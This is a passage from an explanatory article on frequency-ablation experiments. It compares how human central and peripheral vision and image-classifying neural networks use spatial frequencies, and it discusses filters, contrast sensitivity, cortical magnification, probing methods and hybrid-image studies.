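# Removing spatial frequencies to find out what vision models use, compared with human foveal and peripheral vision

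## Spatial frequency and human sensitivity across the visual field

Spatial frequency measures how rapidly light and dark alternate across an image. Print on a page and the texture of bark consist largely of high spatial frequencies, while the broad change from a bright sky to a dark field is mostly low-frequency. Vision researchers have used the idea since the 1950s to describe what people can see, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it to describe what image-recognition software responds to. Both groups now run similar experiments, called frequency ablation, in which they remove or weaken a range of frequencies in a picture and look for a change in behaviour. With human viewers, they often filter only the part of the picture at the centre of gaze, or only the part around it, because people resolve far more detail where they are looking than anywhere else.

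Removing the same spatial frequencies from a picture may not support the same conclusion about a person and a model. This depends partly on how the filter changes the picture and partly on how much of the picture the person could see before it was filtered.

### Gratings and filters

The simplest pattern with a single spatial frequency is a grating, a set of stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly as a sine wave. Four numbers describe it: its frequency, its orientation, its amplitude (how far the brightness swings from the average) and its phase (where the stripes fall). Any digital image equals a uniform grey plus a sum of such gratings. For a square image,

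I(x, y) = mean + Σ A(u, v) · cos[2π(ux + vy) + φ(u, v)]

where x and y run from 0 to 1 across and down the picture, u and v count the cycles of each grating in those two directions, A is its amplitude and φ its phase. The grating's overall frequency is f = √(u² + v²). The Fourier transform is the calculation that finds every A and φ from the pixels. The inverse transform adds the gratings up again and returns the original picture exactly.

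Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, used square-wave gratings, whose hard-edged stripes are an infinite sum of smooth sine waves. The first wave has the same frequency as the grating, the next has three times that frequency and a third of the amplitude, the next has five times the frequency and a fifth of the amplitude, and so on. The edges are sharp because all these waves cross the average at the same places. Shifting their phases at random removes the edges without changing any of the amplitudes.

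A filter multiplies each amplitude by a number H(f), usually between 0 and 1, and leaves the phases alone. A low-pass filter keeps H near 1 for low frequencies and lets it fall for high ones, which blurs the picture. A high-pass filter does the reverse and leaves outlines and fine texture on flat grey. Cutting abruptly from 1 to 0 produces faint ripples alongside every edge, so experimenters mostly use gradual filters. The Gaussian low-pass filter is

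H(f) = exp(−f² / 2s²)

where s sets the width: a grating at frequency s keeps 61 per cent of its amplitude. Subtracting this H from 1 gives the matching high-pass filter. The Butterworth low-pass filter is

H(f) = 1 / √(1 + (f/f₀)²ⁿ)

with a cutoff frequency f₀ and an order n that controls how steeply H falls beyond it. Turning f/f₀ upside down makes it high-pass.

A filter's order affects how much detail remains beyond the cutoff. *Spatial frequency processing in the central and peripheral visual field* (Cajar, Engbert and Laubrock, 2015), an eye-movement study, used first-order Butterworth filters, which have the most gradual cutoff. By the formula above, a first-order low-pass filter leaves 45 per cent of the amplitude one octave (a doubling of frequency) above the cutoff, and 24 per cent two octaves above it. Some image-processing texts omit the square root from the formula, which gives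 a filter that leaves 20 and 6 per cent instead. Pictures with frequencies "removed above 1.26 cycles per degree" can therefore still hold a good deal of fine detail, and two papers that quote the same cutoff may have removed quite different amounts.

The effect of a filter also depends on how strong each frequency is in the image. In photographs of natural scenes, amplitude falls roughly as 1/f, so a grating at twice the frequency is typically half as strong. One reason is that the components of a sharp edge fall off as 1/f, as they do in a square wave. Another is that the world contains objects of every size at every distance, so a scene's statistics stay about the same when the photographer zooms in. This requires each octave to have the same total energy. The number of distinct gratings in an octave grows as f², and energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, so amplitude must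 fall as 1/f to keep the total constant. The 1/f law is an average over many photographs, and some, such as a close-up of gravel, will depart from it.

### Cycles per image and cycles per degree

There are two ways to count frequency, and confusing them is probably the easiest mistake to make when comparing people with models. Cycles per image counts the light–dark alternations across the whole picture. Cycles per degree counts them across one degree of the viewer's visual field, which is roughly the width of a thumbnail at arm's length or a little less. The conversion is a division:

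cycles per degree = cycles per image ÷ width of the image in degrees

Cajar and colleagues showed scenes that were 1,024 pixels wide and filled 38.7 degrees. A grating needs at least two pixels per cycle, one light and one dark, so the finest grating their screen could show had 512 cycles per image. Dividing by 38.7 gives 13.2 cycles per degree, the maximum they report. In the first of their two experiments, the strongest low-pass filter had a cutoff of 1.26 cycles per degree, or about 49 cycles per image. If the viewers had moved back until the same image filled half as many degrees, that cutoff would have been about 2.5 cycles per degree, in a different part of the range of human sensitivity.

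### How much contrast a person needs

Campbell and Robson defined a grating's contrast as its maximum luminance minus its minimum, divided by twice the mean. The threshold is the lowest contrast at which an observer can see the grating, and contrast sensitivity is one divided by the threshold. Suppose a screen has a mean luminance of 500 candelas per square metre, the level they used, and an observer first sees the stripes when the bright bars reach 502 and the dark bars 498. The threshold is then 4 ÷ 1,000, or 0.004, and the sensitivity is 250. Measuring sensitivity at many spatial frequencies and plotting the results gives the contrast sensitivity function.

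Campbell and Robson were the only two observers in their experiment. Each turned a control until a grating was barely detectable, five or ten times for each threshold. With a window two degrees across, sensitivity peaked at 4 cycles per degree and fell on both sides. The small window caused part of the fall at low frequencies. When they enlarged it to ten degrees, sensitivity below 3 cycles per degree rose substantially because more bars were visible. Dimming the screen ten-thousandfold lowered the whole curve and moved it towards lower frequencies. The human contrast sensitivity function therefore varies with pattern size, light level and place on the retina, so anyone who builds a human curve into a filter has chosen, knowingly or not, a particular set of these conditions.

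The study's main result came from comparing fine square-wave gratings, which have hard-edged stripes, with sine-wave gratings. If only the square wave's lowest component reaches threshold, the square-wave grating should be easier to see by a factor of 4/π, or 1.273, because that component's amplitude is larger by that factor. The measured ratio for one observer was 1.280. Observers could not tell the two gratings apart until the contrast was high enough for the square wave's next component, at three times the frequency, to reach its own threshold. At 8 cycles per degree, that took about 40 times the contrast needed to see any stripes. Campbell and Robson concluded that the visual system contains many detecting mechanisms, each sensitive to a limited range of frequencies and working more or less independently. This is much of the appeal of frequency ablation, because if separate mechanisms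 handle separate bands, removing one band should stop one set of mechanisms from responding and leave the others mostly unaffected. However, their evidence comes from faint patterns, and people recognise objects in photographs at contrasts well above threshold.

Exposure time also changes the curve. When a grating appears for only a few tens of milliseconds, observers need more contrast to see it, and the loss is greater for fine gratings than for coarse ones because the visual system adds up weak fine-scale signals over a longer time. Eye movement matters too. Even during steady fixation the eye drifts slightly, sweeping the stripes back and forth over the light receptors, so each receptor gets a flickering signal. Intoy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Consequences of eye movements for spatial selectivity*, used a fast eye tracker to move a 16-cycles-per-degree grating along with the drifting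 eye. Sensitivity fell by 34 per cent when they completely cancelled the motion on the retina, and by about 30 per cent when they doubled it. In another experiment they did not alter the motion, but sorted trials by how much the eye drifted. More drift helped five observers with a grating of 0.8 cycles per degree and hurt them with one of 10. A person's sensitivity to a spatial-frequency band therefore depends partly on how the signal changes over time, whereas an ordinary image classifier receives a single still array of pixels.

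### Away from the point of gaze

Everything so far concerns patterns at or near the fovea, the small central region of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. Sensitivity falls with eccentricity, the distance from the point of gaze in degrees of visual angle, and it falls fastest for high frequencies. Jigo, Tavdy and colleagues (2023), in *Cortical magnification eliminates differences in contrast sensitivity across but not around the visual field*, asked ten observers to judge the tilt of gratings two and six degrees from fixation. The advantage at two degrees grew from about 30 per cent for coarse gratings to about 120 per cent for fine ones.

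The usual explanation is that peripheral vision does the same job as central vision with less brain tissue. Signals from the eye reach the primary visual cortex, or V1, a sheet of tissue at the back of the brain laid out as a distorted map of the visual field. The centre of the field takes up a disproportionately large part of this map. The cortical magnification factor, M, is the number of millimetres of cortex that serve one degree of the visual field, and it drops steeply with eccentricity. Virsu and Rovamo (1979), in *Visual resolution, contrast sensitivity and the cortical magnification factor*, measured thresholds for gratings in central and peripheral vision and found that nearly all the differences vanished when they enlarged the peripheral patterns to cover an equal area of cortex. The highest spatial frequency a person could resolve at a given place was directly proportional to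 M there.

Cortical magnification, M, can be used to predict where a frequency stops being visible. Dividing cycles per degree by M, in millimetres per degree, gives cycles per millimetre of cortex, and on this scale the limit of visibility should be the same across the visual field. Cajar and colleagues took the limit to be about 3.5 cycles per millimetre. A grating of 1.26 cycles per degree reaches that limit where M is 0.36 millimetres per degree (1.26 ÷ 3.5). Using published formulas for M along different directions, they estimated how far from the point of gaze each of their cutoff frequencies stays visible. Vision declines fastest directly above the point of gaze and slowest towards the temple.

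| Spatial frequency (cycles per degree) | Becomes invisible, upwards | Becomes invisible, towards the temple |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 42.4° | 75.3° |
| 1.26 | 36.8° | 63.3° |
| 3.16 | 18.5° | 28.5° |
| 7.94 | 7.9° | 11.6° |
| 10.0 | 6.3° | 9.3° |

In one of the Potsdam conditions, the filter removed frequencies above 7.94 cycles per degree everywhere more than 3.75 degrees from the point of gaze. If the estimates above are right, viewers could have seen those frequencies only within 8 to 12 degrees of that point, so over the rest of the scene the filter removed detail they could not have seen anyway.

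These estimates are rough, as Cajar and colleagues acknowledge, and direct measurements are higher. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) moved a display on rails towards and away from 18 observers, which let them vary the fineness of a grating continuously without resampling it. The average limit at the fovea was 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree. It was 2.3 times lower at ten degrees from the fovea, about 20 cycles per degree, and the median at twenty degrees was 11. Cajar and colleagues estimated that people can no longer see frequencies of 8 to 10 cycles per degree by roughly ten degrees.

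Most of the gap probably comes from the task. Ashraf and colleagues used black-and-white gratings at nearly full contrast, seen with both eyes, and asked only whether anything was there. Observers can detect a grating too fine for the peripheral retina to sample properly, because it looks like a coarser, distorted pattern (aliasing). Telling which way the stripes run is harder and gives lower limits. Ashraf and colleagues also point out that photographs rarely contain high contrast at high frequencies, as the 1/f law describes, so the practical limit for a photograph should be lower than theirs. How much lower depends on the picture, since text on a shop sign would come closer to their conditions than foliage would. People also differ a good deal. At twenty degrees, the sharpest-sighted person in the sample reached about 17 cycles per degree, while the median was 11.

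Cortical magnification does not fully explain sensitivity in the periphery. When Jigo and colleagues enlarged the gratings at six degrees in proportion to the loss of cortex, peak sensitivity matched that at two degrees, but sensitivity to the finest gratings did not recover because they were already at the limit of acuity. Sensitivity also depends on direction. At the same distance from fixation, people see better to the left and right than above and below, and better below than above. For fine gratings, the gap between horizontal and vertical positions was as large as the gap between two and six degrees, and matching the area of cortex barely changed it. Cortical area still matters somewhat, since *Linking individual differences in human primary visual cortex to contrast sensitivity around the visual field* reports that people with more V1 surface devoted to a given direction had higher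 sensitivity there. Because sensitivity varies with direction, a filter that varies only with distance from the point of gaze will remove more visible detail in some directions than in others.

### Scale invariance in the visual cortex

A neuron in the visual cortex responds to light in one patch of the visual field, its receptive field, and these patches grow larger with eccentricity. If peripheral vision is central vision on a coarser scale, as the scaling account holds, the spatial frequency a neuron prefers should fall by the same factor, so that about the same number of cycles always fits into one receptive field. Researchers had assumed this for decades, based on behavioural data and recordings from animals.

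Wiecek, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Frequency Tuning Follows Scale Invariance in the Human Visual Cortex*, tested scale invariance in eight people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. In one session they mapped the size and position of each voxel's receptive field. In another they showed visual noise confined to one narrow frequency band at a time, from 0.5 to 12 cycles per degree, and found the frequency to which each voxel responded most. Multiplying a voxel's receptive field size by its preferred frequency gives the number of cycles per receptive field. As distance from fixation increased from 0.2 to 8.5 degrees, receptive fields grew and preferred frequency fell. Wiecek and colleagues conclude that the number of cycles per receptive field stayed constant in V1 and in the next two areas of the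 visual pathway, V2 and V3.

The evidence is strongest for V1, where the fitted line is close to flat, starting at 0.56 cycles and rising by 0.02 for each degree of eccentricity. In V3 it starts at 0.43 and rises by 0.13 per degree, so the fitted value at eight degrees is more than three times the value at the centre. The three areas did not differ significantly, but with eight participants the study could easily have missed a real difference. Each voxel also pools several hundred thousand neurons, so the result describes populations, and individual cells may depart from the rule.

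A larger study of V1 found a similar pattern. In *Unpacking the V1 map*, Himmelberg, Kwak and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 people and fitted the same type of curve to preferred frequency and to cortical magnification. At r degrees from fixation, preferred frequency was 8.1/(r + 2.1) cycles per degree and magnification was 17.9/(r + 1.2) millimetres per degree. Between two and nine degrees, each falls by about two thirds (preferred frequency from 2.0 to 0.7 cycles per degree), while the amount of cortex per cycle falls only from 2.8 to 2.4 millimetres. The two measures were not proportional across directions around the visual field, where magnification varied about twice as much as preferred frequency. Wiecek and colleagues, who used receptive-field size instead of magnification, found little difference between directions in their cycle count. Both results can be correct, because receptive-field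 size need not follow the amount of cortex exactly.

In filtering experiments, the same cutoff affects the visual cortex differently at different eccentricities, because V1's preferred spatial frequency falls with distance from the point of gaze. Two degrees from the point of gaze, a low-pass filter with a cutoff of 2 cycles per degree cuts at V1's preferred frequency. At nine degrees, the same cutoff is almost an octave and a half above the preferred frequency, so the filter removes much less of what the local tissue responds to best. People can still see frequencies well above the preferred one. Ashraf and colleagues' observers could detect about 20 cycles per degree at an eccentricity where V1 responds most to less than 1 cycle per degree.

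### Peripheral filtering that nobody notices

If people cannot see fine detail away from the point of gaze, a display should be able to leave it out there without their noticing. Engineers wanted such displays because drawing full detail only where the user is looking saves computing power and transmission capacity. In these gaze-contingent displays, an eye tracker follows the user's eyes and the sharp region moves with them.

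Loschky and McConkie (2002), in *Investigating Spatial Vision and Dynamic Attentional Selection Using a Gaze-Contingent Multiresolutional Display*, predicted that a scene should look normal if filtering removes only the frequencies people cannot see at each eccentricity, but that people may notice the filtering if it removes any they can see. They split photographs into 13 sets of wavelet components (small localised ripples, used here much like gratings) and rebuilt the area outside a sharp central window from only some of the sets. In an earlier study, they had flashed such pictures for 150 milliseconds and asked viewers whether the surroundings looked degraded. Viewers did not detect the mildest filter, which kept ten of the 13 sets, even with the smallest window planned for the main experiment, 1.6 degrees in radius. The researchers therefore left that filter out of the main experiment.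 Viewers detected the three stronger filters even when the sharp window reached four degrees from the point of gaze. The mildest of these three weakened frequencies from about 5 cycles per degree upwards, many of which people can see at that eccentricity.

This is decent evidence for the prediction but not a close test of it. A 150-millisecond flash gives viewers little time to notice anything, and a sharp window with uniformly blurred surroundings does not match the gradual decline of human vision. Loschky, McConkie and colleagues (2002) ran a closer test in *The effects of eccentricity-dependent image filtering on saccade targeting in natural images*. People looked freely at photographs whose resolution fell off smoothly, following a model of visual sensitivity that earlier work had tested on gratings. Contrast sensitivity at each eccentricity predicted well when viewers would detect the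 filtering. The filtering changed where viewers looked only when it was much heavier and removed frequencies near the peak of sensitivity at that eccentricity. A fuller version of the work followed in 2005. The laboratory's own account, Kansas State University's *Matching the Drop-Off of Image Resolution in Gaze-Contingent Multi-Resolutional Displays*, describes the result as a display that viewers could not tell from a full-resolution image.

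Peripheral vision has at least two thresholds for loss of detail. Viewers notice the loss at the lower threshold, but their behaviour changes only at the higher one. If filtering the periphery has no effect on behaviour, the filter may have removed only detail the viewer couldn't see, or it may have removed visible detail that the task didn't require. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a separate measurement of visibility at the same eccentricity.

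### The two experiments in outline

In the human experiment, a viewer sits at a fixed distance from a screen, usually with their head on a rest, while a camera records their gaze direction up to a thousand times a second. A computer blends two prepared versions of each scene, one intact and one filtered, around the current point of gaze, so that the filtered region stays either at the centre of vision or outside it as the eyes move. The viewer searches for an object or studies the scene for a later memory question, and the experimenter compares their answers and eye movements with those for unfiltered scenes.

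In the model experiment, images go directly into the model without a screen. The model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of categories. A convolutional network is a classifier that passes small learned filters over the whole image, layer after layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and learns which patches to combine. The researcher takes a trained model and test photographs, applies the Fourier transform to each photograph, multiplies the amplitudes by H(f), transforms back, and counts how many of the filtered images the model still labels correctly.

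The same filter can be applied to pictures shown to a person and to a classifier, but the two start with different input. A standard classifier has no point of gaze and receives the same density of pixels across the whole picture, so the range of spatial frequencies available to it doesn't shrink towards the edges. It also has no viewing distance. A low-pass filter that cuts off at 20 cycles per image therefore has the same cutoff for the classifier every time, while for a person the cutoff in cycles per degree depends on how large the picture appears. If the picture is ten degrees wide, the cutoff is 2 cycles per degree, and the filter removes the band around 4 cycles per degree where Campbell and Robson found sensitivity highest. If the person is close enough for the picture to fill forty degrees, the cutoff is 0.5 cycles per degree, and the filter removes almost everything they would normally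 look at.

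## What it means to use a frequency band

Vision researchers say that people use high frequencies, and the same can be said of a classifier, but the phrase can mean at least five different things. Suppose a classifier labels 90 per cent of a set of photographs correctly, but only 60 per cent after a filter removes their high frequencies. This drop in accuracy is direct evidence that the classifier uses high frequencies in only one of those senses.

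### Five claims and their tests

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| The band carries information about the answer | The best possible decision-maker does better with the band than without it |
| The system can detect the band | The system's responses or internal activity differ reliably with the band's presence or strength |
| The band is sufficient | The system answers correctly when the picture contains nothing else |
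| The band is necessary | The system fails when the picture contains everything except that band |
| The system relies on the band | On ordinary pictures, the system's answers depend on what is in the band |

Whether a band carries information depends only on the pictures and the task. Researchers test this with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible decision from the evidence in the picture. An observer can detect a band that doesn't help with the task. For example, a person can notice the grain in an old photograph without it helping them recognise anyone.

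Sufficiency and necessity are matters of degree, and they are easy to confuse when an experiment divides the picture into just two bands, because removing the low band is then the same as showing the high band alone. Good accuracy on high-pass pictures can be described as "high frequencies are sufficient" in one paper and "low frequencies are not necessary" in another.

Reliance is usually what people want to know about, and it is the hardest to test because a filtered picture is no longer an ordinary one. Perhaps the closest thing to a direct test is to combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies, at normal strength, of a photograph from another category, and see whether the answer changes. This is still imperfect, since no real photograph has a dog's fur inside a cat's outline. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*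 (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates cue preference, meaning which cue determines the answer when two conflict, from feature reliance, meaning how much successful recognition of ordinary images depends on each. A system could use both bands to recognize ordinary images and still follow the same one whenever they conflict. Its confidence would shift after a swap even if its answer did not, so both are worth recording.

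### Three toy classifiers

Three imaginary classifiers show how far these claims can come apart. Each sorts pictures into cats and dogs, in equal numbers.

The adding classifier gets one number from each band, L from the low and H from the high. Both average +2 for cats and −2 for dogs, and they vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier adds them and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. For a cat, the total averages 4 with a standard deviation of √2, so the classifier is right 99.8 per cent of the time. Removing the high band sets H to zero, which leaves only L and reduces accuracy to 97.7 per cent. Removing the low band has the same effect. Each band supplies half the evidence in an average decision, but removing either one lowers accuracy by only about two percentage points. If the averages were +3 and −3, removing a band would cause about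 one more error in every 750 pictures.

For the matching classifier, L and H are each either +1 or −1, and they agree in pictures of cats and differ in pictures of dogs. The classifier multiplies L by H and answers "cat" if the product is above zero and "dog" otherwise, which is always right. If either band is missing, the product is zero, so the classifier calls everything a dog and is right half the time. Neither band alone helps predict the answer, because L is +1 for half the cats and half the dogs, and so is H. The bands also interact, though less strongly, in pictures of real animals, where stripes indicate a different animal on a horse-shaped outline than on a fish-shaped one.

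The rescaling classifier takes all its evidence from the low band. It compares the low frequencies with a stored template of a cat, which gives a match of 4 for cats and 2 for dogs. It then divides the match by the picture's total contrast,

C = √(E_low + E_high)

where E is the energy in each band, and answers "cat" if the result is above 0.3. Every picture has a low-band energy of 36 and a high-band energy of 64, so C is 10. Cats score 0.4, dogs score 0.2, and every answer is right. Without the high band C falls to 6, cats score 0.67 and dogs 0.33, and the classifier calls everything a cat. Its accuracy drops to 50 per cent although the filter removed nothing that distinguished a cat from a dog. The example isn't far-fetched, since vision transformers routinely rescale their internal activity and neurons in the visual cortex do something similar.

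| Accuracy (%) | Intact | High band removed | Low band removed | High band swapped with the other category's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding classifier | 99.8 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 50 |
| Matching classifier | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rescaling classifier | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The matching and rescaling classifiers give identical results in removal tests, even though the matching classifier needs the content of the high band for every decision and the rescaling classifier takes no evidence from it. Removing only the high band would make the adding classifier look almost the same as one that reads only the low band, which would score 97.7 per cent both before and after. Ranking the three by lost accuracy would wrongly suggest that the rescaling classifier uses high frequencies more than the adding classifier does.

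The swap identifies the rescaling classifier, because a high band of normal strength from another image leaves the total contrast unchanged. Removing the bands one at a time distinguishes the other two classifiers. These two tests are enough only because we know how each classifier computes its answer. In a real network, there are many bands and the rule is unknown.

### Information that a network leaves unused

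A frequency band can contain information that a system doesn't use. In the conference poster *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026) compared 18 networks with five ideal observers. The networks and observers all classified pictures from the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 labelled photographs in each of 1,000 categories. The study used critical-band masking, which adds noise to one frequency band at a time to find where it impairs classification most.

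*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian et al., 2023) found that noise disrupts recognition across a band of spatial frequencies at least twice as wide in 76 networks as in people. Later work tried to explain this difference. The wider band might be a weakness, if the networks would do better with a narrower one, or the networks might be using helpful frequencies that people neglect.

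The networks' critical bands were about two octaves wide on average, in line with the earlier work. The ideal observers' bands were low-pass, with sensitivity to noise greatest at the lowest frequencies and falling as 1/f. Peiris and colleagues conclude that networks do not exploit the full range of informative frequencies. If so, finding that a network is unaffected by the removal of a band is weak evidence that the band was uninformative.

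They also measured efficiency with white noise, which covers all frequencies equally, and got about 7 in 100,000 for the networks. Efficiency is conventionally the signal energy an ideal observer needs divided by the energy the tested system needs. By that definition, the networks needed about 14,000 times as much energy as the ideal observer, or 120 times the contrast. How poor this result is depends on what the ideal observer knows in advance. If it had every candidate photograph stored, it would only have to match a noisy picture to its original, whereas a network has to classify new photographs. The shape of the ideal observers' band might also depend on this, so the poster is stronger evidence that networks leave information unused than it is of how much they leave unused.

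A network can be excellent at detecting a frequency band even when a network of much the same type uses that band inefficiently in classification. The 2019 paper *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity* compared networks with an ideal observer at detecting known patterns in noise, a simpler and very different task from sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. It reports that a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, performed optimally with harmonic patterns (gratings) and several kinds of real-world image, including faces, though not with every pattern.

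### Readable from the inside

Researchers can also look for information about frequency bands in a network's internal activity. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) did this with three vision transformers. Two were versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and the third was DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels. They took 10,000 photographs from each of two collections, divided the frequencies into 12 bands, and measured each band's share of each photograph's energy. They then fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers in a given layer, to predict those shares, and tested them on held-back photographs.

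The average correlation between predicted and true shares was 0.26 to 0.42 at the networks' first stage, rose to 0.71 to 0.76 in a middle layer, and fell to 0.51 to 0.56 at the output. All 12 bands were more readable in the middle layer than at the first stage or the output.

The probes cannot establish that the middle layers use spatial frequency most. They recover how much energy a band has but not where its edges and textures lie, which is most of what identifies an object. A probe might also succeed indirectly. Pictures of gravel have a lot of fine detail, so a probe could guess high-frequency energy well from a layer that separates gravel from sky, even if no later layer used that energy. The fall in probe performance towards the output is just as ambiguous, because a band could help to determine the category and then no longer be recoverable. Kitessa and Zhao call their analysis observational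 and suggest controlled interventions as a next step.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues had already studied this problem in language models in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They used BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe could tell from BERT's internal activity whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer. They then erased every direction in that activity from which a linear probe could read the property. Word prediction accuracy barely changed, from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Erasing the part of speech, which a probe could read with 92 per cent accuracy, cut word prediction accuracy from 94 to 62 per cent. Both properties were easy to read, but only part of speech had much effect on word prediction at that point in the model. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries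 in earlier layers.

Erasing directions from a network can do damage whatever they encode, so the team also erased the same number of random directions for comparison. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests, and in two of them random erasure did more harm than targeted erasure. For detailed parts of speech, the original method removed 765 directions, and accuracy fell to 15 per cent with targeted erasure and 5 per cent with random erasure. A more precise method removed only 45 directions, and accuracy fell to 65 per cent with targeted erasure but stayed at 94 per cent with random erasure. In the repeat, the more precise method therefore supported the conclusion that BERT used parts of speech, but the original method could not.

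Erasure tests whether a model needs the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, contrasts erasure with patching, in which researchers copy the relevant part of the internal activity from one input into the processing of another. If the output changes to match the copied information, that information is enough to produce the behaviour. Patching resembles the swap test but takes place inside the network.

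### How much the filter took away

Experiments that filter the image need a similar control. Without one, a large drop in accuracy might mean that the model depends heavily on the kind of detail removed, or that the filter was more destructive than the one it was compared with.

The disagreement over whether vision models rely on shape or texture depends on how reliance is defined. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured it by how much accuracy a network kept when they suppressed one kind of information. A standard ResNet50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but spares strong edges. It kept 28 per cent when they suppressed local shape by cutting each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffling the pieces. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on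 local shape.

Jiang and colleagues objected that shuffling might destroy more of what identifies the category, whatever the network relies on. They represented each picture by a fixed set of simple features and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

1 − J(suppressed) / J(clean)

which is 0 if the categories stay as separable as before and 1 if all separation between them disappears. They then compared Gaussian blur, an ordinary low-pass filter, with a warping of the picture that disrupts shape. At equal levels of damage, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

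The matching is an improvement, but it may not account for the whole reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, and four of the five networks already did worse under blur at the settings used before matching. Their index also measures what a set of simple features can separate, which isn't the same as what an ideal observer could separate. The safest reading is that the size of a drop means little without a suitable comparison, and that the choice of comparison can change the answer.

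### People change bands with the task

Hybrid images apply the swap test to people. In *Coarse blobs or fine edges?*, Oliva and Schyns (1997) combined the low frequencies of one scene with the high frequencies of another, so that the same picture might look like a motorway from close up and a city from across the room.

In one experiment, 24 people in two groups each saw six pictures with a recognisable scene in one frequency band and structured noise in the other. The scene was always in the low band for one group and always in the high band for the other. Then, without any announcement, everyone saw 12 hybrids with a real scene in each band. Each hybrid appeared for 135 milliseconds, and the viewer named the scene aloud. People mostly named the scene in the band they had relied on for the first six pictures. The low-band group named the low-frequency scene 73 per cent of the time, and the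 high-band group named the high-frequency scene 72 per cent of the time. Afterwards, 23 of the 24 said they had noticed only one scene per picture.

The neglected band still had an effect. In another experiment, viewers named the low-frequency scene in one picture and then named a second picture. They took 566 milliseconds on average to name the second picture when it showed the scene from the first picture's high band, and 595 milliseconds when the first picture had noise in its high band. These averages leave out four of the 16 participants, who had noticed the double scenes. The comparison is slightly loose because the slower trials used noise instead of an unrelated scene. Still, in the terms of the table at the start of this section, these viewers seem to have detected the high band without reporting it or relying on it for their answer.

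The band a viewer uses depends on the task as well as on recent experience. In *Dr. Angry and Mr. Smile*, Schyns and Oliva (1999) made hybrids from a man's face and a woman's face with different expressions. The band viewers favoured depended on whether they were judging the person's sex, the presence of an expression, or the type of expression. A preference formed in one task could also carry over to another.

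Viewers in these experiments didn't know that the pictures were hybrids. In *Effects of spatial frequency bands on perceptual decision*, Rotshtein, Schofield and colleagues (2010) told participants that they were, and which band to judge. People found it easier to distinguish houses from flowers using high frequencies, and faces from flowers using low ones. The flower pictures came from the same set in both tasks, so which band was more useful depended on what people were comparing the flowers with. The band they were trying to ignore still interfered with their decisions.

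A statement about which frequencies people use is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task and probably also what the person has just been looking at. An ordinary trained classifier is less flexible because its weights stay the same from one picture to the next and its training fixed the categories it must distinguish. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than a hundred dog breeds, and telling them apart may require fine detail that a person does not need just to say "dog".

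### The argument from analogy

The case for carrying frequency removal over from people to models has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Removing a band from what a person sees reveals whether the person uses it.
2. Researchers can apply the same removal to a model's input.
3. The removal, and the measure of its effect, mean the same thing for the person and the model.
4. So removing a band from a model's input reveals whether the model uses it.

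"Use" has to keep the same meaning throughout the argument. If removing a frequency band shows only that the band is necessary for people, the argument can show at most that it is necessary for models. Concluding that models rely on the band would replace necessity with a different claim.

The premise about people holds only if the person could see the band at that distance from the point of gaze before it was removed. The filter must also not cause other problems, as it did for the rescaling classifier, and the person must look at filtered pictures the same way they look at ordinary ones. The hybrid experiments give some reason to doubt this last condition. If six pictures can shift people to a different band, people shown a block of blurred pictures could learn to rely on low frequencies, and the experiment would then measure how well they adapt.

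A standard classifier has no viewing distance or point of gaze. To apply the same removal to a model as to people, the researcher has to choose how many degrees of visual angle the picture spans, and also a point of gaze if the filter leaves part of the picture unchanged.

The most demanding premise is that removing a frequency band means the same thing for a person and a model. The filter should remove the same usable information for both, and the filtered images should be about equally unfamiliar to both. A person has seen fog, dusk and dirty windows, but a model may have trained only on sharp photographs, in which case the filtered images differ from its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. The task and the scoring also need to match.

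Burgert and colleagues came closer to this than most because they showed the same suppressed pictures to 20 people and a range of networks. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and chose from 16 category names or a button for "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5. Most of the pictures were ones that a ResNet50 had classified with great confidence when they were intact, so the selection was biased towards pictures that suited that network. With local shape disrupted, people kept 76 per cent of their accuracy, the standard ResNet50 kept 28 per cent, and the same design trained with a more modern recipe kept 62 per cent. The modern recipe may have made the network less reliant on local shape or better at coping with broken-up pictures, and either change would raise the score.

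## Filtering scenes in step with a person's gaze

Engineers built gaze-contingent displays to leave out detail that viewers would not miss. Psychologists use them to remove detail that viewers can see and measure how their behaviour changes. The method comes from research on reading. In 1975 McConkie and Rayner masked all of a text except a window that moved with the reader's eyes. In 1979 Rayner and Bertera did the reverse, masking the words at the point of gaze.

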